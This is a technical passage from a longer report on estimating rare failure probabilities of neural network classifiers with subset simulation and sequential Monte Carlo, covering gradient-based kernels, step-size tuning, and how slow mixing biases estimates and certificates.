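The acceptance test stays the same. With β = 0, one such step is an ordinary pCN proposal and always passes. In the worked example, it takes the particle from 3 to 3.35 and changes the energy along u from 11.625 to 11.596. The directions at right angles to u add no error, so the acceptance rate is the same for a digit and a colour image. For a real network, the error depends on how much ∇s changes along the path, which may still vary with image size. Tit and colleagues used the standard scheme.

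The linear example also shows how much computation the gradient can save. With β = 4 and τ far enough away to ignore, pCN proposals without gradients pass the tempered acceptance test about 21% of the time at b = 0.6, and the chain takes around 55 moves to reduce the correlation with the starting point to 0.1. Proposals from the pCN-based gradient step with η = 1 pass 87% of the time, and the chain needs about five moves. Tit and colleagues count a gradient as two network runs, so five moves take at most 15 runs.

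But some of this advantage comes from tempering, which makes the problem harder for a kernel without gradients. Under a hard threshold, the projection u·x varies by only about 1/L, and pCN refreshes it in roughly ten moves. Tempering gives the projection a standard deviation of 1, so it mixes as slowly as every other direction, and the number of moves pCN needs grows like β².

### Kinks and flat gradients

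Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise, so the score is piecewise linear in the pixels. Its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border between pieces. Taking the maximum over wrong classes adds more jumps, and the gradient of V also jumps at the failure boundary. Tit and colleagues say only that their method needs a score with a gradient almost everywhere, which rules out models such as random forests.

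Kinks in the network don't bias the sampler. A velocity change that depends only on the position preserves volume and is reversible even if the gradient there jumps or is wrong, as long as the program always computes the same value at the same point. The acceptance test uses the true energies to correct the remaining error. An inaccurate gradient therefore causes more rejections, and if enough moves are rejected, the particles stop moving.

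The kink at the failure boundary matters most at high β. In the linear example with τ = 4.75 and β = 10, suppose a particle is at 4.6 with velocity 0.5. A MALA step with η = 0.5 moves it across the boundary to 5.5, where there is no longer a push toward failure, only the pull toward the origin. The energy rises by about 3.2, so the move has a 4% chance of being accepted. With η = 0.1 the particle moves to 4.68, and the move is almost certainly accepted. The step size therefore has to shrink in the last stages, which is a good reason to stop once about half the particles fail.

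If the score uses the probabilities that the softmax computes from the logits, its gradient nearly vanishes when the network is confident. With two classes and a logit margin m, the derivative of the score with respect to the margin is about 2e^(−m), or 0.0007 at m = 8 and 4 × 10⁻⁹ at m = 20. In single precision, the larger probability rounds to exactly 1 beyond a margin of about 17, and the gradient can be exactly zero. Scores based on logits, which Tit and colleagues use, avoid this problem.

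A hard threshold is less sensitive to this choice than tempering, because it depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, while tempering also depends on the size of the scores. With two classes, the softmax preserves this ranking until rounding creates ties.

The latent map can also shrink gradients. For uniform noise in a box, the derivative of a pixel with respect to its latent number g is 2εφ(g), where φ is the standard normal density. At g = 3 this derivative is about 1% of its value at g = 0. If failing inputs have many pixels near the edge of the box, the gradient barely moves those pixels, so their movement depends on the random part of the step.

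### The 2023 comparison

Tit and colleagues compared four samplers:

- H-SMC uses tempering and HMC, with automatic tuning of the step and the number of steps J.
- MALA-SMC is the same with J fixed at 1.
- RW-SMC is the same with a pCN proposal in place of the gradient steps, although the name stands for random walk.
- MLS-SMC is the splitting method of Webb and colleagues, in their own implementation and with p0 = 0.1.

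They measured cost in network runs.

On the linear example, every sampler made 20 moves per stage, and each setting ran 200 times with up to 1,024 particles. At p = 10⁻⁶, the gradient methods had a smaller average relative error at small budgets, but the difference disappeared at larger ones. At p = 10⁻¹², they were clearly better at every budget, and RW-SMC did badly. The calculation above accounts for much of this, since pCN under tempering would need around 170 moves per independent particle near β = 7. HMC and MALA performed about equally well.

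Each network test added uniform noise to a correctly classified image. The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units. The ImageNet tests used one photograph each for MobileNetV2, which has 53 layers and about 3.4 million parameters, and ResNet18, which has 18 layers and about 11 million parameters.

| Network | Noise ε | Reference p | RW-SMC | MLS-SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.15 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | too low at small T | far too low at small T, agrees from T = 500 |
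| MNIST | 0.18 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | less bias, more scatter than gradient methods | far too low at small T, rises with T |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.13 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | clearly too low at T = 10 | too low, and zero in some runs |
| ResNet18 | 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | less bias, more scatter than gradient methods | always zero |

On the harder MNIST problem, the random-walk estimates at small T were too low by orders of magnitude. With a single move per stage, HMC and MALA estimates were also too low, MALA's less so, but with five moves both were close to the reference. MLS-SMC needed at least 500 moves per level to reach the same average, and its estimates varied much more. MALA was slightly more efficient than HMC, so these results give no evidence that longer trajectories justify the extra gradient evaluations, though Tit and colleagues suspect that their automatic choice of J was far from optimal.

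The MNIST figures cover 100 runs per setting and the ImageNet figures cover 50. Both show the average of the log estimates, which is lower than the log of the average estimate whenever the estimates vary between runs. Part of the apparent bias therefore comes from this variance, though slow mixing also tends to make estimates low.

The MNIST reference values warrant some caution because they come from long runs of H-SMC itself, with 4,096 particles and 200 moves per stage for the rarer failure, and 1,024 particles and 50 moves for the other. If HMC systematically missed part of the failure region, the reference would miss it too. Tit and colleagues report that all the methods converge to the reference for large enough T, which is somewhat reassuring, but on the rarer problem the MLS-SMC runs with 200 or more moves used only 8 or 16 particles. For p = 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, plain Monte Carlo could have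 resolved this doubt with about 600 million samples, fewer than the five billion Webb and colleagues used on a similar network.

H-SMC and MLS-SMC differ in more than their kernels. H-SMC uses tempering and moves latent Gaussian vectors, while MLS-SMC uses a hard threshold and moves pixels in a box. They also advance in stages of different sizes. Uniform steps in the box mix so slowly for images of these sizes that MLS-SMC would probably do badly with any schedule, so its failure on ResNet18 is weak evidence about whether gradients help.

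RW-SMC differs from the gradient samplers only in its proposal, so comparing them isolates the effect of the gradient, and the gradient samplers do better. But this shows only that gradients help once the sampler uses tempering. The comparison omits pCN with a hard threshold, which Tit and colleagues had themselves used two years earlier. On the linear example, that kernel is the rejection version of Wang and colleagues, which reached a relative error of 52% at p ≈ 10⁻⁹ with fewer than 9,000 runs. Neither study tests whether gradients would beat it on an image classifier once the compute for backpropagation is counted.

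### Work since 2023

There has been little further work on gradient-based kernels for rare network failures. In the closest recent study, Parulekar and Liu use a kernel that takes its gradient from the input distribution instead of the score. They tested it on transformers with one, two and four layers, for target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. When the loss treated over- and underestimates roughly alike, their method beat the strongest earlier method on two of the three models and tied on the third. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, the earlier method did better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu attribute their worst underestimates to a poor fit of the Student-t distribution rather than to slow mixing, so a better kernel would not fix them.

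Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use gradients outside the kernel. They search for failing inputs with adversarial attacks, then draw samples near them and reweight the results. They report accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but acknowledge that the method depends on the attack and can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs. Millard, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Utilising Gradient-Based Proposals Within Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers*, put Langevin moves into a similar particle method, but their particles are network weights and their aim is training. Their Langevin version had a lower average prediction error than the random-walk version on all six datasets, though the error bars overlapped on some.

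All of these methods need access to the model's internals. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) describes gradient-guided sampling as powerful when accurate derivatives are available but less applicable to black boxes. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) runs subset simulation using only prompts and responses, so it has no gradient to use.

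## Setting the step size and the number of moves

After picking a kernel, a tester still has to choose its step size and how many times to apply it. With short steps, candidates nearly always pass but the copy ends up next to the survivor it came from, while with long steps most candidates fail and the copy stays where it was. In the 1953 paper that introduced their algorithm, Metropolis and colleagues warned about steps that are too short or too long, as Zuev and colleagues recount.

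### Acceptance rate and distance travelled

The expected squared jump distance combines both effects in one number. It is the average of

|x_{t+1} − x_t|²

over the moves of a chain that already follows its target, and a rejected candidate counts as a jump of zero. For each coordinate it equals 2v(1 − ρ), where v is the coordinate's variance and ρ is the correlation between its values before and after one move. Longer jumps therefore mean lower correlation. *Adaptive Hamiltonian and Riemann Manifold Monte Carlo Samplers* (2013) traces the measure to Pasarica and Gelman. The true efficiency of a chain depends on correlations over many moves, but these are hard to estimate, so they used the correlation over a single move instead.

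The table shows how pCN behaves in the linear example at L = 4.26, the last threshold before failure when p = 10⁻⁶. The distances are per coordinate in the directions perpendicular to u, where an independent draw would give 2. All figures for the linear example in this section are original calculations.

| Step size b | Candidates that pass | Expected squared jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91% | 0.002 |
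| 0.1 | 82% | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 65% | 0.026 |
| 0.3 | 49% | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 0.062 |
| 0.6 | 14% | 0.055 |
| 0.8 | 3% | 0.021 |

The best step size is about 0.48, at which the chain accepts one candidate in four. A chain that accepts 91% of candidates covers less than a twentieth as much squared distance per move, even though its acceptance rate looks healthy.

The best acceptance rate also depends on which distance the tester measures. If the tester measures only movement along u, the exponential approximation from the pCN section gives a best rate of about 35%.

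### Where 0.234 and 0.44 come from

Testers usually tune the acceptance rate instead of the jump distance, because it is easy to measure and theory provides targets for it. For a long time the target was a rule of thumb of 30% to 70%. Gelman, Roberts and Gilks then derived the 23.4% random-walk target mentioned earlier. According to Zuev and colleagues, the three found that the best rate is 44% in one dimension and falls to about 23% in many dimensions, and that 23% is roughly right from six dimensions upwards.

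That analysis does not include a threshold. Papaioannou and colleagues nevertheless use a target acceptance rate of 0.44 for pCN in any number of dimensions. Every pCN candidate passes the density test, so whether the particle moves depends only on the candidate's score. They argue that this amounts to sampling a single variable, the score, above a level, so the one-dimensional target should apply. They call this a conjecture and support it with simulations in 100 dimensions, on one flat boundary and two curved ones. Zuev and colleagues found a similar range for the coordinate-wise algorithm, whose efficiency was nearly constant at acceptance rates between 30% and 50%.

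In the linear example, both groups' measure of efficiency depends only on the projection u·x. Aiming for a 44% acceptance rate there reduces movement in the other directions by about a fifth, and a real network's score may depend on those directions too.

Neither target applies to a random walk under uniform noise in a box or to MALA. Without a score test, the best acceptance rate is 13.5% for the random walk in a box and 57% for MALA. Aiming for 23.4% in the box reduces the speed by only about 9%. A failure region in several separate pieces is a bigger problem, because a particle can move around one piece with exactly the recommended acceptance rate and never reach the others.

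Zuev and colleagues also repeat advice from Gelman, Roberts and Gilks that a step that is too long is better than one that is too short. This makes sense for the coordinate-wise algorithm, because coordinates that fail their own test keep their old values, so an overlong proposal changes fewer of them. It is bad advice for pCN near a high threshold. In the linear example at L = 4.26, halving the best step reduces the squared jump distance by 45%, while doubling the step reduces it by about 98%, because only one candidate in a thousand still passes.

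### Why the step has to shrink as the levels rise

Particles lie closer to the threshold as it rises, so a step of a given length is more likely to take them below it. In the linear example, the approximate pCN acceptance rate 2Φ(−bL/2) depends only on the product bL, so b must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/L to keep the rate constant. With exact acceptance rates, the step size that gives 44% acceptance falls as follows.

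| Threshold L | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 | 4.26 | 6.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size b | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

Zuev and colleagues saw the same trend for the coordinate-wise algorithm in 1,000 dimensions. By the sixth level, the best standard deviation of the proposal had fallen to about 0.4 for a linear score and about 0.3 when failure meant lying outside a large ball. At high levels, efficiency changed sharply with the step size but hardly at all with the acceptance rate near its best value, which is a good reason to choose the step size by targeting an acceptance rate.

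Tuning the step size helped moderately in their tests. At p = 10⁻⁶ with 1,000 particles per level, using the best step size at each level reduced the relative error to about 80% of the error with a fixed standard deviation of 1. The fixed step would need about 1.6 times as many particles to reach the same accuracy. The gain was larger for rarer failures.

### Adjusting the step during a run

The best step is unknown in advance, so most programs adjust it as they run. A particle's step should be set from the earlier moves of other particles. The step then stays fixed while that particle moves, which avoids the bias that can arise when a particle's own history sets its step. The cleanest solution is to find a step for each level in a pilot run and then use those fixed steps in a separate run, but the pilot uses part of the computing budget.

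Zuev and colleagues suggest a simple scheme for subset simulation. The program runs a few chains at a time and keeps the step fixed within each chain. The first few chains use a standard deviation of 1. The program then shortens the step for the next few if fewer than 30% of candidates pass, and lengthens it if more than 50% do.

Papaioannou and colleagues give a more precise version for pCN:

1. Put the survivors in random order and divide them into batches, each with 10% to 20% of them.
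2. Run the chains in the first batch with a common step size b = λ. At the first level λ starts at 0.6, and at later levels it starts at the last value from the level before.
3. Measure the acceptance rate a of the batch.
4. Add (a − 0.44)/√i to log λ, where i is the number of the batch, and cap b at 1.
5. Go on to the next batch with the new step.

In the linear example at L = 4.26, suppose the program starts with a step of b = 0.6, which is too long. About 14% of candidates pass, so the first correction is −0.30 and the step drops to 0.44. If the acceptance rates equal their averages, the next two values are 0.40 and 0.38, and the step continues toward 0.34.

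The scheme of Webb and colleagues uses the particle's own history, halving a chain's step when its acceptance rate is below 0.234 and otherwise multiplying it by 1.02. At that rate, it takes 35 increases to undo one halving. As described in the paper, the adjustment happens once per level, so a run with six levels can lengthen a step by only about a tenth. This bias toward shorter steps helps somewhat, because the step has to shrink as the levels rise. But a tester should start with a step that is clearly too long, because the scheme lengthens steps too slowly to correct one that starts too short.

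The Last Particle method controls its pCN strength s, where b = s/√(1 + s²), with the aim of holding the rejection rate roughly constant. After each replacement, the program does the following:

1. If the copy accepted fewer than 90% of its T candidates, multiply s by γ, a number slightly below 1.
2. Otherwise, compare the new lowest score with the current level. If the relative gain is below 1%, divide s by γ.

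A target of 90% is surprisingly high because, in the linear example, steps that pass 90% of the time cover about a twentieth of the squared distance that the best steps cover. But the image tests probably never got near the target. They used γ = 0.999, so s needs almost 700 replacements to halve, and the MNIST runs made at most about 200. Starting from s = 1.5, the step size b could fall only from 0.83 to 0.78.

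In the linear example at L = 4.75, a step that long is accepted about 1% of the time, so at least two copies in three would reject all 40 of their candidates and never move. These replacements still count towards the number required to certify the network, so copies that never move make the test more likely to certify a network that can fail. A real network's score may allow longer steps than a linear score, but a scheme that can only change s by less than a fifth can't correct a bad starting value. For ACAS Xu, γ was 0.99, which allows s to halve about every 70 replacements.

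HMC has two settings, the time step η and the number of steps J. The acceptance rate is no use for choosing J, because it can be high even when the chain never moves. For example, with exact motion under a standard normal, a trajectory of duration 2π returns to its starting point, so every candidate is accepted but the jump distance is zero. Alexander Buchholz, Nicolas Chopin and Pierre Jacob use the jump distance to tune both settings in *Adaptive Tuning Of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Within Sequential Monte Carlo* (2018).

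Tit and colleagues used this method in their 2023 experiments. They describe it as a genetic algorithm that updates each particle's settings after every application of the kernel. In such an algorithm, settings that produce long jumps spread through the population and the others disappear. This is safe if the program assigns the settings at random, but less safe if each particle keeps the settings that worked well at its own position.

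Jump distance also has a weakness here, because it favours long trajectories regardless of how many gradients they require. *Adaptive Hamiltonian and Riemann Manifold Monte Carlo Samplers* notes that adding steps to a trajectory almost always gives better samples, so a fair comparison has to account for the number of gradients as well as the distance.

### A fixed number of moves or a stopping rule

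Most published runs use a value of T fixed in advance, anywhere from 1 to 2,000. In 2021, Tit and colleagues instead chose T roughly in proportion to the inverse of the rejection rate. Raising T as rejections fall makes sense, because fewer rejections usually mean shorter steps. In the linear example, though, the rejection rate for short steps is proportional to b, while the number of moves needed grows as 1/b². When the rejection rate halves, the chain therefore needs four times as many moves, but their rule only roughly doubles T.

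They also varied T on a linear score, with 1,000 runs for each combination of T between 25 and 200 and N between 2 and 100. The failure probability was exactly the critical value, about 10⁻⁹ judging by the number of network calls. The test wrongly certified in 2.6% to 5.2% of runs, against a nominal 5%, with no clear trend in T. These runs must have used shorter steps than the MNIST settings produce, or far more of them would have ended in a certificate. The result fits the earlier estimate that the projection u·x needs only about ten moves. Because a linear score depends only on that projection, the result is weak evidence about scores that depend on many directions.

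The alternative is to keep moving the particles until their current values are only weakly correlated with their starting values. The program computes this correlation across particles after each round of moves, and stops once it falls below a bound or T reaches a cap. Tit and colleagues included such a rule in 2023, also from Buchholz, Chopin and Jacob, but they set the cap so low that the rule never took effect. All their results are therefore for a fixed T and don't show how well the rule works.

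The tester has to decide which values to compare. In the linear example at L = 4.26, the score is nearly uncorrelated with its starting value after about ten moves, while the other directions need around 75 moves for the correlation to fall to 0.1. A rule based only on the score would stop much too early for a network in which those directions matter. The correlation estimate is also noisy when N is small. With 64 independent particles, its standard error is about 0.12, so meeting a bound of 0.1 on the score alone is weak evidence that the chains have run long enough.

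The rule must stop all particles at the same time. Stopping each particle after its tenth accepted move, for example, would favour positions that particles often leave. Redrawing until a candidate passes causes the same error.

### Dividing a million network calls

Suppose the budget is 10⁶ network calls and the true failure probability is 10⁻⁶. With p0 = 0.1, the run has six levels but needs only five refills, because it can stop once it reaches failure. If it moves every particle at each refill, it makes N + 5NT calls. With p0 = 0.5, it has 20 levels and 19 refills. The table compares four ways to use the budget on the linear example, with pCN at its best step size. The relative error assumes independent particles, so it is a lower limit. The last column gives the correlation that remains in the directions perpendicular to u after the last refill.

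| p0 | N | T | Rounds of moves | Lowest relative error | Correlation left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,900 | 20 | 100 | 7% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 100 | 500 | 16% | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 52% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2,600 | 20 | 380 | 9% | 0.6 |

With a linear score, 20 moves are enough to refresh the projection, so the run with 9,900 particles should come close to its 7% error. The short chains of subset simulation do even better here because they use only about 5.5 calls per particle in total, so the budget allows about 180,000 particles. Scaling up the results that Wang and colleagues got with the same kernel gives an error of about 3%.

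If the score depends on the slower directions, the 7% no longer holds, because copies of the same survivor still have much in common after 20 moves. How much this adds to the error depends on the network, and the tester usually doesn't know the amount. Using 2,000 particles and 100 moves reduces this risk, but leaves about a fifth as many particles as 20 moves would allow. Going from 100 to 1,000 moves has almost no benefit with pCN in this example and leaves too few particles for a useful estimate. A random walk in a box would need far more than 1,000 moves to cover an image's range. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 particles and 1,000 moves for it, which would use up the whole budget a tenth of the way through the first refill.

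Cutting T to 5 when p0 is raised to 0.5 is risky, because Webb and colleagues found biased estimates at p0 = 0.5, and more moves reduced the bias. The combination is attractive because the levels are closer together and each lineage goes through more refills. With T = 5, the budget also allows about 10,400 particles, and the lower limit on the error falls to 4%.

### Moving the survivors, and running on a GPU

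Moving only the new copies and leaving the survivors in place saves calls. Guyader and colleagues did this in their original algorithm, while Webb and colleagues move every particle to keep correlations from building up over several levels. At p0 = 0.1, moving every particle adds only about 11% to the calls, which seems worthwhile. At p0 = 0.5 it doubles them, but it is also more necessary, because half of the unmoved survivors pass the next level too and would stay in place again. The Last Particle method discards one particle at a time, so moving every particle would multiply its calls by N.

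The number of calls is also a poor guide to running time on a graphics processor (GPU). A GPU can run the network on many particles at once, but it still has to make the rounds of moves one after another. In the table, the run with 200 particles makes 5,000 rounds of small batches, and the run with 9,900 makes 100 rounds of large ones. If the network is so small that 200 inputs leave most of the GPU idle, the first run could take many times longer for the same number of calls. The two runs would take about equally long if the network is large enough to keep the GPU busy even on 200 inputs.

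The Last Particle method with two particles has almost nothing to run in parallel on a single image, so Tit and colleagues tested 100 MNIST images at once. The adaptive scheme of Papaioannou and colleagues also wastes parallel capacity, because with 100 survivors in batches of ten, it needs 90 rounds of ten inputs per level instead of nine rounds of 100. On a GPU it is faster to use one step size for the whole level, based on the previous level's acceptance rate and shortened slightly to allow for the higher threshold.

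## How slow mixing spoils the estimate

Mildly slow mixing only makes the estimate vary more from run to run. In worse cases, most runs return a value that is far too low, and the error bars computed from those runs do not reflect this.

### The error at one level

Au and Beck derived a formula for the relative error δ of the survival fraction at one level when they introduced subset simulation. As Papaioannou and colleagues give it,

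δ² = (1 − P)/(N·P) × (1 + γ),

where P is the true fraction. The first part is the squared error for N independent particles, and γ is the penalty for correlation along the chains:

γ = 2 × sum over k from 1 to 1/p0 − 1 of (1 − k·p0)·ρ(k).

Here ρ(k) is the correlation between two pass/fail results k moves apart in the same chain, where a particle passes if it reaches the next level. With p0 = 0.1, each chain has ten states, so k runs from 1 to 9.

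γ is 0 if successive states are independent and 9 if the chains never move, since every ρ(k) is then 1. With a γ of 9, 1,000 particles are only as informative as 100 independent ones. A correlation that falls by about 30% with each move gives a γ of about 3.

The table applies the formula to p = 10⁻⁶ with N = 1,000 and six levels. The first level always has γ = 0 because its particles are independent draws. The third column is the square root of the sum of the six squared errors, which is the usual way to combine them. The last column shows the result if the errors at all levels are perfectly correlated instead.

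| γ | Independent particles that N is worth | Relative error, levels uncorrelated | Relative error, levels fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.23 | does not apply |
| 3 | 250 | 0.43 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 100 | 0.68 | 1.6 |

Values of γ of 3 and above occur in practice. When Wang and colleagues tested the linear example at p = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, the rejection kernel had a relative error of 43%, whereas independent particles would have given 24%. If correlation along the chains caused the whole difference, γ was about 2.7. The same calculation gives nearly 7 for coordinate-wise Metropolis and about 0.5 for bouncing with an exact hitting time.

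γ is slightly different for runs that keep only the last of T positions. Suppose each survivor gets ten copies, which then move independently. With a reversible kernel, the path from one copy back to the survivor and out to another is equivalent to 2T moves along a single chain, so γ is 9ρ(2T). If the correlation falls by only 5% per move, γ is still about 1.2 at T = 20.

### Errors that carry over between levels

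The survivors of one level are the starting points for the next. If a level happens to have too many particles in a promising part of the input space, its survival fraction comes out too high, and the surplus particles can raise the next fraction as well. Papaioannou and colleagues give the approximation that allows for this:

squared relative error ≈ sum over all i and j of δ_i·δ_j·ρ_ij,

where ρ_ij is the correlation between the estimates at levels i and j. Setting every ρ_ij to 1 turns the root of the sum into δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_6. For chains that never move this is 0.095 + 5 × 0.3, or about 1.6, compared with 0.68 from the usual sum.

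Even 1.6 greatly understates the relative error when the kernel never moves. If the levels are fixed and each survivor is copied equally often, the run is plain Monte Carlo with 1,000 draws. Its estimate is the share of the original inputs that fail, and its relative error at p = 10⁻⁶ is about 32.

The formula goes wrong because it treats the 100 chains at each level as independent. A γ of 9 accounts for the ten copies made at the current level but not for copies made at earlier levels. The average number of different inputs above each successive level is 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and so on. Using these numbers in place of N gives relative errors of 9%, 30%, 95%, 300%, 950% and 3,000% for the six factors, and the squares of these errors add up to the squared error of plain Monte Carlo.

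Reported error bars therefore tend to be too small. Most are calculated from the usual sum, which Papaioannou and colleagues say has been adequate in several applications but underestimates the true error in most cases. Error bars based on N alone, with γ = 0, are even narrower.

Estimating γ from the run only partly helps, because ρ(k) measures only whether particles pass the next level. If a network's slow-mixing directions determine which particles can rise further two levels later, γ can look small at the current level, and the error appears only afterwards.

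### Right on average, low in most runs

With fixed levels, the expected value of the estimate is exactly p for any kernel that leaves the level distributions invariant. The proof uses the product of the running estimate at level k and the share of particles in any fixed region of the input space. The expected value of this product is the probability that a random input lies in that region and scores at least L_k.

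That is true of the initial draws, and it stays true when we discard the particles below the next level and multiply by the surviving share. Copying survivors at random, with the same expected number of copies for each, doesn't change the average share of any region. Moving the copies doesn't change it either, because the kernel is invariant. At the last level, the average share of the whole space is p.

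This argument holds even if the particles never move. With N = 100, p = 10⁻⁶ and a kernel that leaves every particle in place, a run finds a failure only if one of the 100 initial draws is a failure, which happens about once in 10,000 runs. That run returns about 0.01, and the others return zero. The average is still 10⁻⁶, but a tester who repeated the run 1,000 times would have a 90% chance of getting only zeros. An error bar computed as a percentage of a zero estimate would also be zero.

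The same thing happens to a lesser degree with kernels that work. An estimate can be many times too high but can't fall below zero, so a few very high values balance many slightly low ones. A product of several noisy factors is often close to lognormal (its logarithm is roughly normal). The median is then p/√(1 + δ²), where δ is now the relative error of the whole estimate. A relative error of 0.68 puts the median 17% below p, and a relative error of 1.6 puts it 47% below.

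Using very few particles has this effect even with perfect moves. In the Last Particle method with N = 2 and p = 10⁻¹⁰, the typical run halves its estimate 46 times and returns 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, about 7,000 times too low. Fewer than 1% of runs reach failure within 30 steps, but they contribute more than 90% of the average estimate.

Slow mixing increases the scatter between runs, which makes the typical run's estimate even lower. The errors that Tit and colleagues measured on MNIST and ImageNet in 2023 were also underestimates. Averaging more runs corrects the underestimate only if there are enough runs to include the rare high estimates.

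### When the run chooses its own levels

The proof above doesn't cover levels chosen from the particles, which introduce a bias of order 1/N. This bias is easy to calculate if every level starts with fresh independent particles. With N = 1,000 and p0 = 0.1, the program sets the level at the 100th best score and multiplies the estimate by 0.1. Because that score is random, each level inflates the estimate by a factor of 100/99 on average. The bias is therefore 1% per level, or about 5% over five levels, which is small compared with a relative error of at least 23%. If slow mixing leaves the particles in groups of ten identical copies, the same calculation with 100 groups gives a bias of 11% per level.

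Setting the level at the 101st best score, so that the 100 survivors lie strictly above it, removes this bias completely. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case*, proved this for any number of discarded particles. They also showed that discarding a single particle at a time gives the lowest variance and cost when N is large. The relative error is then about √(ln(1/p)/N), or 12% for p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 1,000. (The formula in their introduction has ln(1/p) outside the root, which contradicts their own cost formula.)

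These results assume that every replacement is an independent draw from the level distribution, which Bréhier and colleagues call "a severe limitation". They note that Metropolis moves introduce a bias, and correlations between particles, that disappear only as the number of moves goes to infinity, but they do not analyze the size of this error. They expect the qualitative conclusions to hold for real samplers, and describe the ideal case as the best performance the method could reach. They also say that a version of the algorithm can be unbiased without the independence assumption, but that the results on variance and amount of computation require it.

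A tester should therefore read √(ln(1/p)/N) as a lower limit on the error. Cérou and Guyader allow Markov chain moves in their analysis of adaptive levels, but their results describe the limit as N grows. Plain Monte Carlo also converges in that limit, so convergence alone doesn't mean 1,000 particles are enough for a slow kernel.

Papaioannou and colleagues name a second source of bias, the correlation between the estimates at different levels. With fixed levels this correlation causes no bias, because the proof above holds however strong it is. The correlation does increase the scatter and so lowers the typical estimate, but the average stays correct.

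### Shared ancestry

Each time a run discards nine tenths of its particles, some earlier survivors are left with no descendants. With N = 1,000 and p0 = 0.1, each of the 100 survivors of the first level has ten copies, and on average one of the ten passes the second level. Even if the moves refresh the score perfectly, so that every copy passes with probability 0.1, all ten fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The 100 survivors of the second level therefore descend from only about 65 of the survivors of the first.

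The table shows how many of the first 100 survivors still have descendants among the particles that pass each level, ending with failure at p = 10⁻⁶.

| Level | Score refreshed perfectly | Particles never move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 65 | 10 |
| 3 | 49 | 1 |
| 4 | 40 | 1 |
| 5 | 33 | 1 |
| 6 | 29 | 1 |

A real kernel falls somewhere between the two columns. If a copy keeps part of its survivor's score, the families that start with the highest scores pass more often and replace the others sooner. Drawing the copies at random loses slightly more families than making ten copies of each survivor. For p = 10⁻¹², the first column would end at about 16.

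Common ancestors do no harm if the moves have erased everything the descendants inherited. But in an image classifier, the moves may change some features of the noise very slowly, such as a broad pattern of light and dark that pushes the image towards a particular wrong class. The final 1,000 particles then contain at most 29 independent versions of that pattern, all inherited from inputs that passed the first level. Passing that level doesn't show that a pattern is useful near failure. If the patterns that lead to failure are rare among ordinary inputs, a run can easily start without one, and copying particles can't create it.

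Making more moves per level helps only if there are enough of them to change the slowly mixing feature. Otherwise, the moves change only the rest of the input, and the particles look more diverse than they are.

### Two failure regions that no move connects

When there are two separate failure regions, the region a particle occupies is an extreme case of a slow feature. In a harmless version, the network in the linear example fails when u·x is at least 4.89 or at most −4.89, with a total probability of about 10⁻⁶. Half the initial particles lie on each side. Once the level is high enough to leave a gap between the sides, ordinary pCN steps can't cross it.

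From then on, the share of particles on each side drifts at random. With N = 1,000, the share on one side has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points by the time the run reaches failure, so a 60 to 40 split is common. With N = 100, one side disappears in about a quarter of runs. This drift doesn't affect the estimate of p, because particles on both sides have the same chance of passing each level. But anyone who uses the failing particles to learn how the network fails would see too much of one side and too little, or nothing, of the other.

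The estimate does suffer when the two sides differ. Change the score to

s(x) = max(u·x − 5.2, 2.33·(−u·x − 4.77)).

The network now fails on the right when u·x reaches 5.2, which has probability 10⁻⁷, and on the left when u·x falls to −4.77, which has probability 9.2 × 10⁻⁷. The score on the left starts low and climbs steeply. The table shows which inputs lie above each level and what share of them is on the left.

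| Probability of reaching the level | Right side, u·x at least | Left side, u·x at most | Share on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.29 | −3.09 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | −3.54 | 2% |
| 10⁻³ | 3.11 | −3.87 | 5% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.77 | −4.15 | 16% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 4.41 | −4.43 | 48% |
| 10⁻⁶ (failure) | 5.20 | −4.77 | 90% |

At the first level, a pCN step of b = 0.75 takes a particle from the right to the left less than once in ten million attempts, so resampling alone must raise the share on the left from 1% to 90%. It can do this because particles on the left pass more often (20% of them reach the second level, compared with 10% on the right), and the run copies the ones that pass. On average, the shares are exactly right.

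A single run with N = 1,000, however, starts with an average of one particle in the left tail, and 37% of runs start with none. When there is only one, all ten of its copies fail the next level about 11% of the time. If copies mix perfectly within their own side, about 42% of runs have no particles on the left side by the last level.

Runs that lose the left side return roughly 10⁻⁷, ten times too low. The others average 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, which brings the overall mean back to the true value. In the runs that lose the left side, the particles on the right behave exactly as they would if the left side didn't exist, so the acceptance rate is normal and γ is small. The error bar might be 30% of the estimate, even though the estimate misses nine tenths of the failures.

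Raising T from 20 to 20,000 would change almost nothing in this example, because the kernel would still hardly ever cross the gap. Raising N to 10,000 would start ten particles on the left and reduce the chance of losing them all to about 0.02%. If the starting region were rarer, N would have to rise in proportion. Importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution and reweights the results, can fail in a similar way. He, Ding and colleagues (2020) warn that on black-box learned systems it can underestimate without any diagnostic detecting it.

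### What the Last Particle certificate assumes

An estimate that is too low is dangerous when a tester uses it to declare a network safe. The Last Particle test of Tit and colleagues directly certifies that p is below the critical value p_c once a run has completed m steps without a failure. Its error-rate guarantee holds only if every replacement particle is independent of the others.

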